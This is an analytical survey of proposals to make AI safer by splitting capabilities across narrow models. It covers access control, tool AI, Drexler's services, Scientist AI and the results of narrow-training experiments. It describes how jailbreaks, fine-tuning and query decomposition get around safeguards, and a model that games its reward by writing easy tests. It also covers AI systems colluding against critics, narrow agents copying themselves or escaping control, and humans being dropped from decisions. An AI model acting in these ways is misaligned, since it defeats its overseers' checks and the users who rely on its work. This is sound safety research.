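# Splitting AI capabilities across narrow models as a safety strategy

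## Narrow models, general models and three ways to split capabilities

Some proposals for making AI safer would split its capabilities across many systems that each do one kind of work, instead of building one system that does everything. A company might run one model for biology and another for writing software, and keep the riskier of the two under tighter control. Proponents hope that no single system would then have enough skill to do great harm, either on its own or when a person misuses it. K. Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services is the best-known version, but engineers have since developed several technical forms that protect against different risks.

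### Where a model's capabilities come from

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, along with some similar numbers, are the model's parameters (also called "weights"), and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. An algorithm sets the parameters during training. The model makes a prediction about an example, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters so that the error would be slightly smaller next time.

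The first and largest phase is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of data. For a language model, this usually means guessing the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A model improves at chemistry because it has to predict chemistry papers, and at programming because it has to predict code. It learns virology the same way, without developers having to choose to teach it.

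Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and AI companies fine-tune their chatbots to decline dangerous requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, cites evidence that training a model to decline such requests has a rather shallow effect compared with pretraining, and that anyone able to fine-tune the model again can easily undo it.

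The developer then deploys the model, which means putting it to use. People normally use it as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Most users send requests to the company's servers and never have a copy of the parameters. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and fine-tune them on their own hardware.

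### Narrow and general

A narrow model is competent in one domain or a few, and weak elsewhere. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It does this far better than any human, but it cannot write an email. A general model, or generalist, is competent across most domains of knowledge and work. The model behind a chatbot can write an email, fix a program and explain why a protein's shape matters.

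The line between narrow and general models is less clear than the two examples suggest. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as AI that performs one task, or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. They class AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, as general-purpose, because people can adapt models of its kind to predict how proteins interact or to design small ring-shaped peptides. The definition in the European Union's AI Act is also based on tasks. It appears in *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and requires competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". If one counts domains instead, AlphaFold 3 is narrow, since everything it does concerns the structure of molecules. Domains are the more useful unit here, because a split is meant to keep whole bodies of dangerous knowledge apart.

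A narrow model can still be harmful. Biology is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, and a narrow model can be extremely good at it. Even a model that is good only at biology could help someone find a more potent pathogen.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task, and a capability profile as a set of capabilities. It divides the training data into N parts, where part 1 is a general core and each other part belongs to one sensitive domain. A profile is then a subset of the N parts that includes the core. The developer wants a model that predicts the chosen parts well and the rest badly. With four sensitive domains there are 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles, from the core alone to all five parts.

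### Least privilege

The case for limiting what a system can do is older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed eight principles for designing secure computers, including least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their paper begins with the example of an airline where a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, and a gate agent can also print the list of everyone booked on his flight. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to a manager at the right level.

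Their reasons carry over to AI quite directly. An accident or error does less damage if the program at fault could reach little in the first place, and when somebody does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit. They gave the military rule of need-to-know as an example of the same principle. (One word does not carry over. In the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that admits its holder to some object. In AI research it is a skill.)

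*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) points out that deployed language models almost never follow the principle. Every customer of a large AI company queries the same parameters, whatever the customer wants. Part of the difficulty is defining "access" inside a model. An operating system can lock a file, but what a language model learned from virology papers is spread across parameters that it also uses for other things.

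### Three things that people call splitting

The most literal way to split capabilities is to train separate models on separate data. A developer trains one model on text with the virology removed (data filtering), trains another on everything, and gives the second only to people who need it. Roland and colleagues call this a gold standard for access control. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) agrees that it is robust, since the knowledge is "physically absent" from the restricted model, but considers it impractical because a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of variants. Sixteen profiles, for example, would take sixteen training runs. This is mainly a problem if each variant is a near-complete generalist with a subject or two missing. It is much less of a problem for models that are narrow from the start, because a model that only predicts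 protein structures does not need the general core.

A second approach is to train one network with parts that the developer can switch off. During training, the developer steers what the model learns from virology papers into a module, a part of the network assigned to that domain. With the module off, the network should perform like one that never saw the papers, and a single training run can serve all sixteen profiles. Wybitul outlined a version that also uses the module as an alarm. When the model activates its virology module, an outside program checks whether the user has clearance and stops the answer if not. A user who found a way to keep the module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge in it. Wybitul had not built this version; Roland and colleagues trained networks with removable modules the following year.

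Rauba and colleagues switch off something less specific than a domain. They rewrite the large tables of parameters in a network as sums of simple pieces in a fixed order, and for each request they compute with only the first g pieces:

$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_i A_i$$

Here $B_i$ is a column of one matrix and $A_i$ is a row of another. Raising g can only add to the computations the network can perform, so g controls how much privilege the model has. Least privilege then becomes an optimisation problem of choosing g for each request to minimise its average while keeping the average task score above a target. The choice depends on signals from the request, such as the prompt and data about the user, so someone who can fake those signals can raise g.

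The third approach keeps one general model intact but lets different users use it for different things. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might both ask it in the same words. Wybitul proposes sorting the model's outputs by risk and requiring credentials before releasing the sensitive ones. Moderate-risk outputs would require an identity check, which costs under two dollars per user, and high-risk outputs would require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Some developers have already experimented with tiered access.

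### Removing a capability and withholding it

These approaches differ most in whether the developer removes a capability or withholds it, which means leaving it in the model's parameters and putting an obstacle in front of it. Shah and colleagues consider removal complete when restoring the capability takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. By that standard, the difference between removing and withholding is a matter of degree that researchers can measure. For example, if restoring a capability takes a thousandth of the effort of creating it, the model still had the capability.

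Shah and colleagues also describe the routes an attacker might take. An attacker can write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, fine-tune the model through a service the developer offers, or obtain the model's parameters. The three kinds of split differ greatly in how well they resist these attacks, at least when each works as its designers intend.

| Kind of split | Jailbreak | Fine-tuning | Possession of the parameters |
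|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Finds nothing to draw out | Has to teach the skill afresh | Restricted model still lacks the skill |
| One network with modules | Finds nothing while the module is off | Has to teach the skill afresh | Full copy includes the module; a copy without it lacks the skill |
| One model, restricted users | Reaches the skill if it succeeds | Can strip the safeguards cheaply | Skill comes with the parameters |

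Using separate models removes a capability, while restricting users only withholds it. Modules can do either, depending on how the developer handles them. If a developer deletes the virology module and publishes the rest of the network, the published copy lacks that module's virology capability. If the developer keeps the module on its servers and turns it off for most customers, the capability is only withheld, and a thief who takes the whole network gets it too.

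The top row of the table is an ideal. Filters miss some material, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with enough data and computing power could restore part of a capability even in a model that never saw the filtered material, since the attacker would simply be training it. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability a model already has, often only appears to remove it. Shah and colleagues report an ongoing dispute over whether any unlearning method truly removes knowledge from the parameters.

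### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a harmful purpose. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues separate the two by asking who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, such as a hacker who gets a model's help with an attack on critical infrastructure. In misalignment it is the AI system itself. Their example is an imagined model that writes software and is rewarded according to how many of its changes go into use. The model learns to aim at getting changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code, so it writes mediocre tests that are easy to pass.

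Checking users can help against the hacker but not against the misaligned AI programmer. Requiring a biosafety certificate screens the virologist, not the model. The model that answers her has its full set of capabilities whatever her intentions are, so if its aims are bad, it could do harm even if she is honest.

Removing a capability can in principle help with both, because a system that cannot cause a certain harm will not cause it, whoever the adversary is. Shah and colleagues call this an inability argument, and in 2025 they thought it might soon stop applying to general models. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that multiple developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Splitting is a way to keep using the inability argument for each narrow model after it has failed for a general one.

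The argument applies less to misalignment. A model needs virology to help with a pathogen, and most of that knowledge is in papers that a developer can identify and leave out of the training data. The misaligned programming model needs only programming skill and some knowledge of what reviewers check, and a developer could not remove those and still have a product. The split may stop that model from doing harm in biology, but it does not change the model's aims or stop it from writing bad tests.

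### Two claims to test

Whether splitting lowers risk depends on two claims. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at a score of τ on some task. The first claim is that each of the models M₁ to Mₙ scores below τ, even after testers have tried hard to raise its score. The second is that the best system anyone can assemble from these models also scores below τ.

To check the first claim, testers can give a model exam questions or practical tasks, or measure how much further people get in a difficult task with its help. They also need to try to restore the capability. Roland and colleagues fine-tune their larger models on 512 passages from the missing domain, about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and then measure again. A good result holds only for the amount of effort the testers put in. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same difficulty in 1975. They wrote that preventing all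 unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and that proving it had been met would mean showing that every possible threat had been anticipated.

The second claim does not follow from the first. Wybitul describes how an attacker can break a request that any safeguard would catch, such as how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, into ordinary questions like the one about surface proteins, and then combine the answers. This is composition, the joining of outputs to do what none does alone. The orchestrator is the person or system that divides the task and assembles the results. In Wybitul's case all the answers come from one model, but an orchestrator with several narrow models could send each question to the model best at answering it.

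The strictest arrangement in Saltzer and Schroeder is complete isolation, in which neither information nor control flows between compartments. People will rarely accept this for narrow AI systems, because they want those systems largely to combine their results. A fair test of the second claim must therefore let the tester access all the systems at once and carry results from one to another.

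## The case for many narrow systems and the objections to it

Several writers have proposed building limited AI systems instead of one that can do everything. Many of their proposals use the phrase "tool AI", but they limit different things. Some would let a system know as much as possible but stop it from acting. Others would restrict its tasks, and only a few would restrict its knowledge.

### Systems that answer but do not act

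Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He was reviewing a charity that hoped to make a superintelligent AI safe by giving it goals friendly to humans. If the charity built one, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that its goals were friendly, partly because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment first.

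The alternative he had in mind was something like Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it or not. A program of this kind has a set of data D and a measure P of how good an action would be, and it computes

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} P(A; D)$$

which is the action with the highest score. A tool shows A* to the user, along with its likely results and some alternatives. An agent carries A* out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost all modern software, and so could leave the acting out. If the tool needed more data, it would recommend collecting some.

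Karnofsky wanted a tool version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not a set of narrow systems. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at almost everything. He thought a tool AGI could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent. He wanted to avoid a system that acts on its own conclusions before anyone knows how to make it safe.

Readers soon found weak points in the proposal. In the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one reader imagined a user who asks a tool for peace on earth and accepts the top-ranked plan, which leaves only crickets alive two years later. The tool has no aims of its own and deceives nobody, but the user approves the plan without understanding it. Another reader pointed out that people can use tools to build agents, and Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push them to do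 so.

Scientist AI is a more detailed design for a system that answers without acting. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide it into two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the available observations and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how likely Y is. In the usual notation of probability theory, it approximates

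$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

where D is the observations and T runs over the theories. Each query has exactly one correct value, so a perfectly trained machine would have no freedom to pick an answer for its effect on the world. A real one would only come close, and reducing the remaining error is an important part of the research plan.

Bengio and colleagues, drawing on work by David Krueger and the physicist Max Tegmark, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to act in the world. They think that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI can be as intelligent as its builders like, but it has no goals and can act only by reporting probabilities. A narrow system may have goals and act on them, but it is intelligent only within a small domain. They suggest that a Scientist AI could write the training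 data for narrow systems, in domains that developers choose because skill in them would not help a system escape.

The same paper admits that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. The user would ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, take that action, feed in the result and ask again. As a defence, it proposes a second Scientist AI that estimates the probability of harm from each question or answer and blocks the answer if the estimate is too high.

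### Systems that each do one job

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from many systems, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, whereas Karnofsky and Bengio both start from one very knowledgeable system. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that performs some task with bounded results, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service might translate, another might design aircraft, and others would coordinate them. When no service exists for a task, another service develops one. The whole collection can therefore do anything an AGI could, and Drexler remarks that "comprehensive" means much the same as "general" in AGI.

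Drexler argued against a picture then common among AI safety researchers, in which a single AI rewrites itself until it is superintelligent and then uses its power to pursue its own goals. He agreed that AI would speed up AI research, perhaps enormously, but he expected this to happen through many separate research tools, whose finished products would not modify themselves. He argued that few people would have a practical reason to build the self-modifying agent, since services could do everything it could.

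Drexler's report is partly a forecast and partly advice, and it rules out very little. It allows for agents with bounded tasks. He thought somebody would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so. He also saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

A service can have a bounded task without being a narrow model. Drexler's main example is a translator, which would work better with deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry but would still take in one text and put out another. That limit may be reassuring about misalignment, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since a jailbreak might extract the translator's knowledge of chemistry. Drexler also lists ways to make a model narrow by restricting what it knows, such as limiting how much information it receives or training it only on material for its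 task.

In 2023, Drexler looked back at the report in light of language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single technology could translate, summarise and write code. Developers were adapting general models to particular jobs through fine-tuning and prompts, so he concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He also conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that packing broad abilities into one system would be needlessly complex, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

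### Keeping three properties apart

Aguirre (2023) proposes the most explicit prohibition in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised in 2025. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, with Tegmark and others. Tegmark also argues for building controllable tools instead of AGI. *Keep the Future Human* treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, is extremely capable but narrow, and a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable.

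In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says that systems with two of the three properties are more useful but riskier, and would take major effort to manage. He would forbid superintelligence and systems that have all three properties to a high degree. *Keep the Future Human* proposes enforcing this with hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability at about the human level.

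Aguirre would let developers join limited systems into larger ones, and cites Drexler as a source for the idea. No component would be close to AGI, but the whole would be general and capable. People would make the important decisions. Any autonomous part would come with a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Aguirre admits that autonomy, generality and capability are hard to keep apart, because pushing very hard on one tends to increase the others.

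| Proposal | What it would build | What it would rule out | Narrow knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (Karnofsky) | A general adviser that displays its conclusions | A system that carries out its own conclusions | No |
| AI services (Drexler) | Many systems with bounded tasks, including the task of developing new services | Nothing outright, though it advises against general, self-modifying agents | Sometimes |
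| Tool AI (Aguirre) | Systems with at most two of the three properties, alone or joined together | High autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system; superintelligence | Sometimes |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | A general system that estimates probabilities | Goals in that system, and almost all ways of acting | No, but it could help train narrow systems |

An argument for one of these proposals therefore does not always support narrow models. The case for narrow models depends on four premises: that nobody can misuse a capability a system lacks, that a system needs broad knowledge to act independently of people, that a narrow system is easier to check, and that separately trained systems are unlikely to share an aim or collude.

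### Nobody can misuse a missing capability

This is true of any single system, almost by definition. But narrowing a system offers no protection against the capabilities it keeps. In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described turning a drug-discovery model towards toxic compounds to see what would happen. The model proposed many, including some known chemical weapons.

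Splitting can confine a dangerous domain to one model, so that fewer people need access to it, but those people could still misuse it. Drexler accepted that services could help people do intentional harm, and hoped that other services would help detect and stop them. Aguirre observes that a malicious person with enough money could already hire chemists to make a weapon, but would have trouble finding and persuading them. A capable AI system might supply the chemists' skill without their reluctance. He would therefore restrict which powerful models developers may release for anyone to modify. A world of narrow models would also need this restriction on access.

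Wei Dai, a computer scientist who debated the services model with Shah in the comments on Shah's summary, raised a problem with relying on defensive services. A service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be would have few historical examples to train on, and a narrow system could easily miss what is new about the situation. The forecaster may need general reasoning ability, and by the time developers have that, they will already have used it to create many risky technologies. Dai also expected it to be hard to limit access to the simpler services that people would use to build the defensive ones. Shah agreed that this seemed right. If so, people in a world of narrow systems could have the means to attack for some time before the best defences are available.

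### Acting independently takes broad knowledge

Bengio and colleagues think that systems like AlphaFold and chess programs are unlikely to have the general knowledge they would need to escape human control. A plan to take control of humanity would presumably be long and complex. The researchers argue that if developers choose a domain that does not involve skills such as persuasion and hacking, they can have strong assurances that the system will not escape by itself, even if it is superhuman at its job.

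Narrow systems have also solved several "grand challenges" of AI, including chess, that people had expected to require far more general systems, as Ngo notes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. The difficulty of a task is therefore not a reliable sign that it requires a general system.

Aguirre's auction bot can act on its own with hardly any knowledge of the world, but the premise is about escaping control, not autonomy in general. For escape, the choice of domain matters more than the number of domains. A model that only writes and attacks software is narrow, but it could copy itself onto other computers. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a narrow agent might find a way to create more capable versions of itself. A programming model seems the most likely to do so, and programming is one of the jobs that companies most want AI to do.

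Another difficulty is that some jobs look narrow but aren't. Aguirre gives the example of driving. Fairly small AI systems can drive reasonably reliably, but driving reliably enough to be safe requires extensive knowledge of the real world. A developer of self-driving cars might therefore make its system broader to make it safer.

### Narrow systems are easier to check

A translation service has one kind of input and one kind of output, so testers can collect texts, compare translations and estimate how often the service fails. Drexler argued that products with a fixed purpose are well suited to long testing before release, and that engineers can reuse well-tested components in new systems. They can also test a component separately. For example, a model that predicts what people will approve of is easier to judge by itself than inside an agent that may have a reason to deceive its testers.

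Aguirre hopes for mathematical proof, which is stronger than testing, that a system has certain properties, such as that a person can shut it down. In 2025 he thought such proofs were possible for quite short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to make them possible for much more complex ones, including the ordinary software wrapped around a model. But a proof that the off switch works could be just as valuable for a general model, so such proofs support Aguirre's wider programme more than they support using narrow systems.

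Testing each system separately also leaves their interactions untested. Twenty systems can form 190 pairs, and more than a million groups of two or more. Testers could ignore most of these combinations if they knew which systems people would connect. Drexler's services are supposed to communicate through clearly defined channels, which would let people see what passes between them.

A commenter on Shah's summary described how those channels might become less clear, using the example of a language service that supplies a text classifier, a keyboard's autocorrect and a translator. All three work better if developers use their errors to adjust the shared language service, which gives developers a good reason to train everything together. Shah replied that the representations passing between the services would then become harder for people to interpret. The four services would still be nominally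 separate, but testers would know much less about what each one received from the others.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, thought this part of the case faced a trade-off, because more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. His point means that the easiest systems to check may be the ones customers want least. It does not refute the premise, which compares a narrow system with a general one.

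### Separately trained systems are unlikely to collude

Drexler wanted some AI systems to propose plans and others to look for flaws in them. This fails if the critics help the planners deceive people. Drexler thought people could readily prevent such collusion by giving the systems different knowledge, abilities and roles, making the planners compete, and using critics that keep no memory of earlier rounds and so cannot return favours.

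Bengio and colleagues are more worried about collusion. If two AI agents can each achieve their goals more easily by cooperating in ways that harm people, cooperation is the rational choice, even if their goals differ and nobody programmed them to cooperate. They count this as a risk for narrow agents too, since each may have skills that the other lacks. They consider collusion especially likely between copies of one system, or between a system and its improved successors, because these may share goals by construction. Training systems separately helps with that case, but agents with different goals may still benefit from cooperating. Drexler's precautions are meant to make such cooperation difficult.

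Even without any collusion, checks are worth much less if the systems share a flaw. Suppose that three critics each miss a dangerous plan 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or once in a thousand plans. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the critics have some common flaw that makes all of them miss it. The probability becomes

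$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051$$

which is about 50 times higher. The figures are invented, but they show why adding more critics does little once a common flaw is the main problem. Using a hundred critics instead of three would still leave the probability at about 5%.

Narrow models may share flaws, because developers often make them by fine-tuning the same general model. They can also learn from data written by one general model, as in the plan to have a Scientist AI train them. Bengio and colleagues rely on the Scientist AI being safe and having no goals. If it had a hidden flaw, it might pass that flaw to every model it trained. Developers who want independent critics may therefore have to vary the models' pretraining as well as their tasks, which costs far more. Experiments are needed to answer the separate question of whether narrow training makes a model's aims any safer.

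### Joining the services into an agent

Drexler stressed that a system of agents need not behave like a single agent. Shah's summary compares this to game theory, where rational players can together produce results that no single rational player would choose. But people might join services together because they want an agent. In the comments on Shah's summary, Dai asked why somebody could not connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and then connect the combined system to the internet.

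Shah replied that this would differ from the agent that Drexler had in mind. Nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal, and what it did would depend on what people asked for. People could also read the plan before the other service carried it out. Dai objected that even a planner with a bounded task, such as finding a cure for cancer, might return a plan that involved deceiving people or causing human extinction. Dai added that anyone in a hurry to build an agent could skip the human-readable version and have the planner write directly for the other service. Shah still felt that dangerous steps in a plan would be easier to deal with than dangerous goals inside an AI, but could not really say why, and agreed that the difference did not clearly solve any major problem.

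Ngo described how people might stop being involved in decisions without anyone being reckless. If a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carried it out, the company would have little reason to keep the executive. It might then merge the two systems and give them an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Shah answered that people are cautious about important decisions, and that keeping a person in charge would have little downside if AI did most of the thinking. He compared it to how he uses Google Maps, where he almost always follows the directions but checks that the road is not closed.

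The general agents of 2026 confirm Dai's point that joining systems together takes little work. Developers commonly build an agent by running a language model in a loop. The model proposes a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the next prompt. This is very close to what Bengio and colleagues feared a user might do with a Scientist AI. It also shows that Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting can be separated, but that separating them gives little protection because anyone can recombine them.

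These agents are much weaker evidence about whether a collection of narrow services would drift towards a goal nobody gave it. Most of them are built around a general model, which Drexler's design was meant to avoid. Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding such agent-like behaviour as a topic for further study.

### Whether one system has to hold the whole plan

Ngo's other main objection was that many complex tasks do not divide neatly. Ngo's example was writing the objection itself, which required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind almost the whole time, even as that impression kept changing. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo doubted that people could specify what each module should do and how modules should communicate, but did not object to modules as such. An internal structure found freely through training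 usually works better than one that people designed.

Shah made the same point, noting that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts, and that robotics seemed to be going the same way. He expected services to come first because they need less computing power, but he expected a single system to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

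Drexler replied in emails to Shah that a unified agent seems simpler and more flexible only because its mechanisms are hidden, and that it still has to do all the work that separate services would do in the open. Shah agreed that the mechanisms are hidden, but still expected integrated systems to gradually replace modular ones, given enough data and computing power.

The evidence on performance now favours Shah and Ngo. At the start of 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI matched good programmers on software tasks of a few hours but did worse than people on longer ones. General models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One broadly trained model can evidently carry out a fairly long plan.

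Drexler also hoped that people would have powerful services before anyone built a general agent, and could use the time to prepare defences. Dai asked why there would be any delay if someone could assemble an agent from the services as soon as they existed. Capable general agents were in fact built before a comprehensive set of separate services existed.

Aguirre's answer to this is to limit computing power, so it does not depend on narrow systems winning in open competition. He wants the limits partly because he accepts that modular systems may take more engineering than one enormous network. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the language model GPT-4, so limits that stopped the largest general models would leave plenty of room for systems like it. The case for narrow systems then depends on governments agreeing to such limits and enforcing them.

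Ngo's claim about dividing tasks has held up less well than the claim about performance. Companies now run large teams of agents that split long projects among themselves, so a good deal of complex work does divide. But the agents in a team are often copies of the same general model, and any of them could do the others' jobs. These teams have Drexler's division of labour without the division of knowledge, and limiting an agent to one job doesn't make it safer if it has the same knowledge as all the others.

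## Whether a narrow model can be trained to a high level

Narrow models can only replace general ones if they perform their tasks well. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark observe that the most competent AI systems in any domain are usually competent in every domain. The best models for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. This breadth could be only a by-product of training on broad data, or it could be part of what makes the models good. The researchers tested two ways of making a narrow model: training it from scratch on narrow data, and cutting down a general model.

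### A task that networks learn in stages

Their main experiment uses an artificial task about parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. The network receives a string of ones and zeros. The first few positions are switches, each standing for a subtask with its own fixed set of positions in the rest of the string. When one switch is on, the network has to work out whether the number of ones in that subtask's positions is odd or even. The training data includes the right answers but doesn't mark which positions count.

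When several switches are on, the network has to count the ones in all of their positions together. Suppose there are three subtasks and the string after the switches is 101101011.

| Switches on | Positions that count | Bits there | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 9 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Odd |
| B | 2, 5, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | Odd |
| C | 3, 7, 8 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | Even |
| A, B and C | All nine | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 6 | Even |

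A network that can already do A, B and C has a shortcut to the combined answer, because it can ignore the nine bits and combine three answers instead. With 1 for odd and 0 for even,

$$y_{ABC} = (y_A + y_B + y_C) \bmod 2 = (1 + 1 + 0) \bmod 2 = 0$$

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by two.

The real experiment had 64 positions after the switches and four subtasks of four positions each, so the composite task depended on 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on equal amounts of the composite task and each of the four subtasks. Within two billion samples, 27 of them learned the composite task, typically in the first 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the composite task, and none learned it within two billion samples, even though it made up just a fifth of the first group's training.

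Parity is hard to learn directly because a partial solution does no better than guessing. Even if a network has found 15 of the 16 positions, the missing bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even. Almost no small adjustment to the parameters therefore reduces the error, so training has little to guide it. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four, so a network can learn the simple subtasks. It then needs only the parity of four answers to do the composite task. Training on a broader set of tasks thus acts as a curriculum, in which learning the simple tasks makes the harder one learnable.

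If this explanation is right, networks with more layers should do better, because one layer can work out the simple answers and the next can combine them. Only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task, and they took longer. Widening that layer until the network had as many parameters as the deeper one did not help (16 of 40). But even the single-layer networks learned faster from the broad data than from the composite task alone. They have no second hidden layer in which to combine the simple answers, so some of the benefit of breadth must have another cause.

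Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and do not know whether real tasks show effects of similar strength. Most real skills reward partial learning. A model that has learned half the rules of Python predicts the next word of a program much better than one that has learned none. A narrow domain may also include the simple skills a model needs to learn first. A collection of Python files has short scripts as well as large programs, so a model trained only on Python might learn those skills from the scripts. The experiment is more worrying for domains that depend on some basic skills from outside the domain.

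### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

If a skill does need broad training, a developer could train a general model first and then remove most of it. One method is pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network, such as single units with all their connections. To choose which parts to delete, Michaud and colleagues scored each part g by how much the error L on the wanted task changes without it:

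$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{-g})\right]\,\right|$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, θ₋g is the same parameters with part g switched off, and E is an average over examples of the wanted task. The researchers deleted the parts with the lowest scores first, then retrained what was left. A language model has too many parts to switch off one at a time, so they estimated its scores from the slopes that a training algorithm already computes.

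The first experiment tried to remove one of two composite tasks from parity networks while keeping the other. The two tasks had no subtasks in common, but they shared units within the network, so performance on the wanted task fell quickly as units were removed. A short period of retraining could restore it, but in many networks retraining could also restore part of the unwanted task. The degree of sharing varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting values.

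Things went better when they first trained the network further on the wanted task with a penalty called group lasso. The training algorithm then minimises

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

The square root measures the overall size of one unit's parameters. For example, a unit with parameters 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking a unit from 0.1 to 0 lowers the sum as much as shrinking one from 5 to 4.9, so training tends to eliminate weak units completely. If the penalty used the squared size, the reductions would be 0.01 and 0.99, and many weak units would survive. After 10,000 steps of training with the penalty, the researchers could delete more units without losing the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. However, they tried to recover it only briefly, and an attacker could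 try for longer.

Distillation is the main alternative to pruning. A small "student" network learns to match the outputs of a large "teacher", including the probabilities that the teacher assigns to wrong answers. A teacher might assign a scrawled 4 a 90% chance of being a 4 and an 8% chance of being a 6, which gives the student more information than the label "4" would.

Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on handwritten digits. Their general network recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and they wanted a much smaller one that recognised the even digits with at least 97% accuracy. For a given size, pruning generally needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. With fewer than 25 hidden units, only aggressive pruning reached the target consistently.

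For language models, the narrow task was to predict the next token in Python files. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and retrained it on Python. The pruned model needed much less data to reach a given error than models of similar size that learned Python from scratch or by imitating a larger Llama model. Group lasso was less useful here, since pruning and retraining alone seemed more efficient. The researchers describe their result as tentative, partly because they did not adjust the training settings for each model size.

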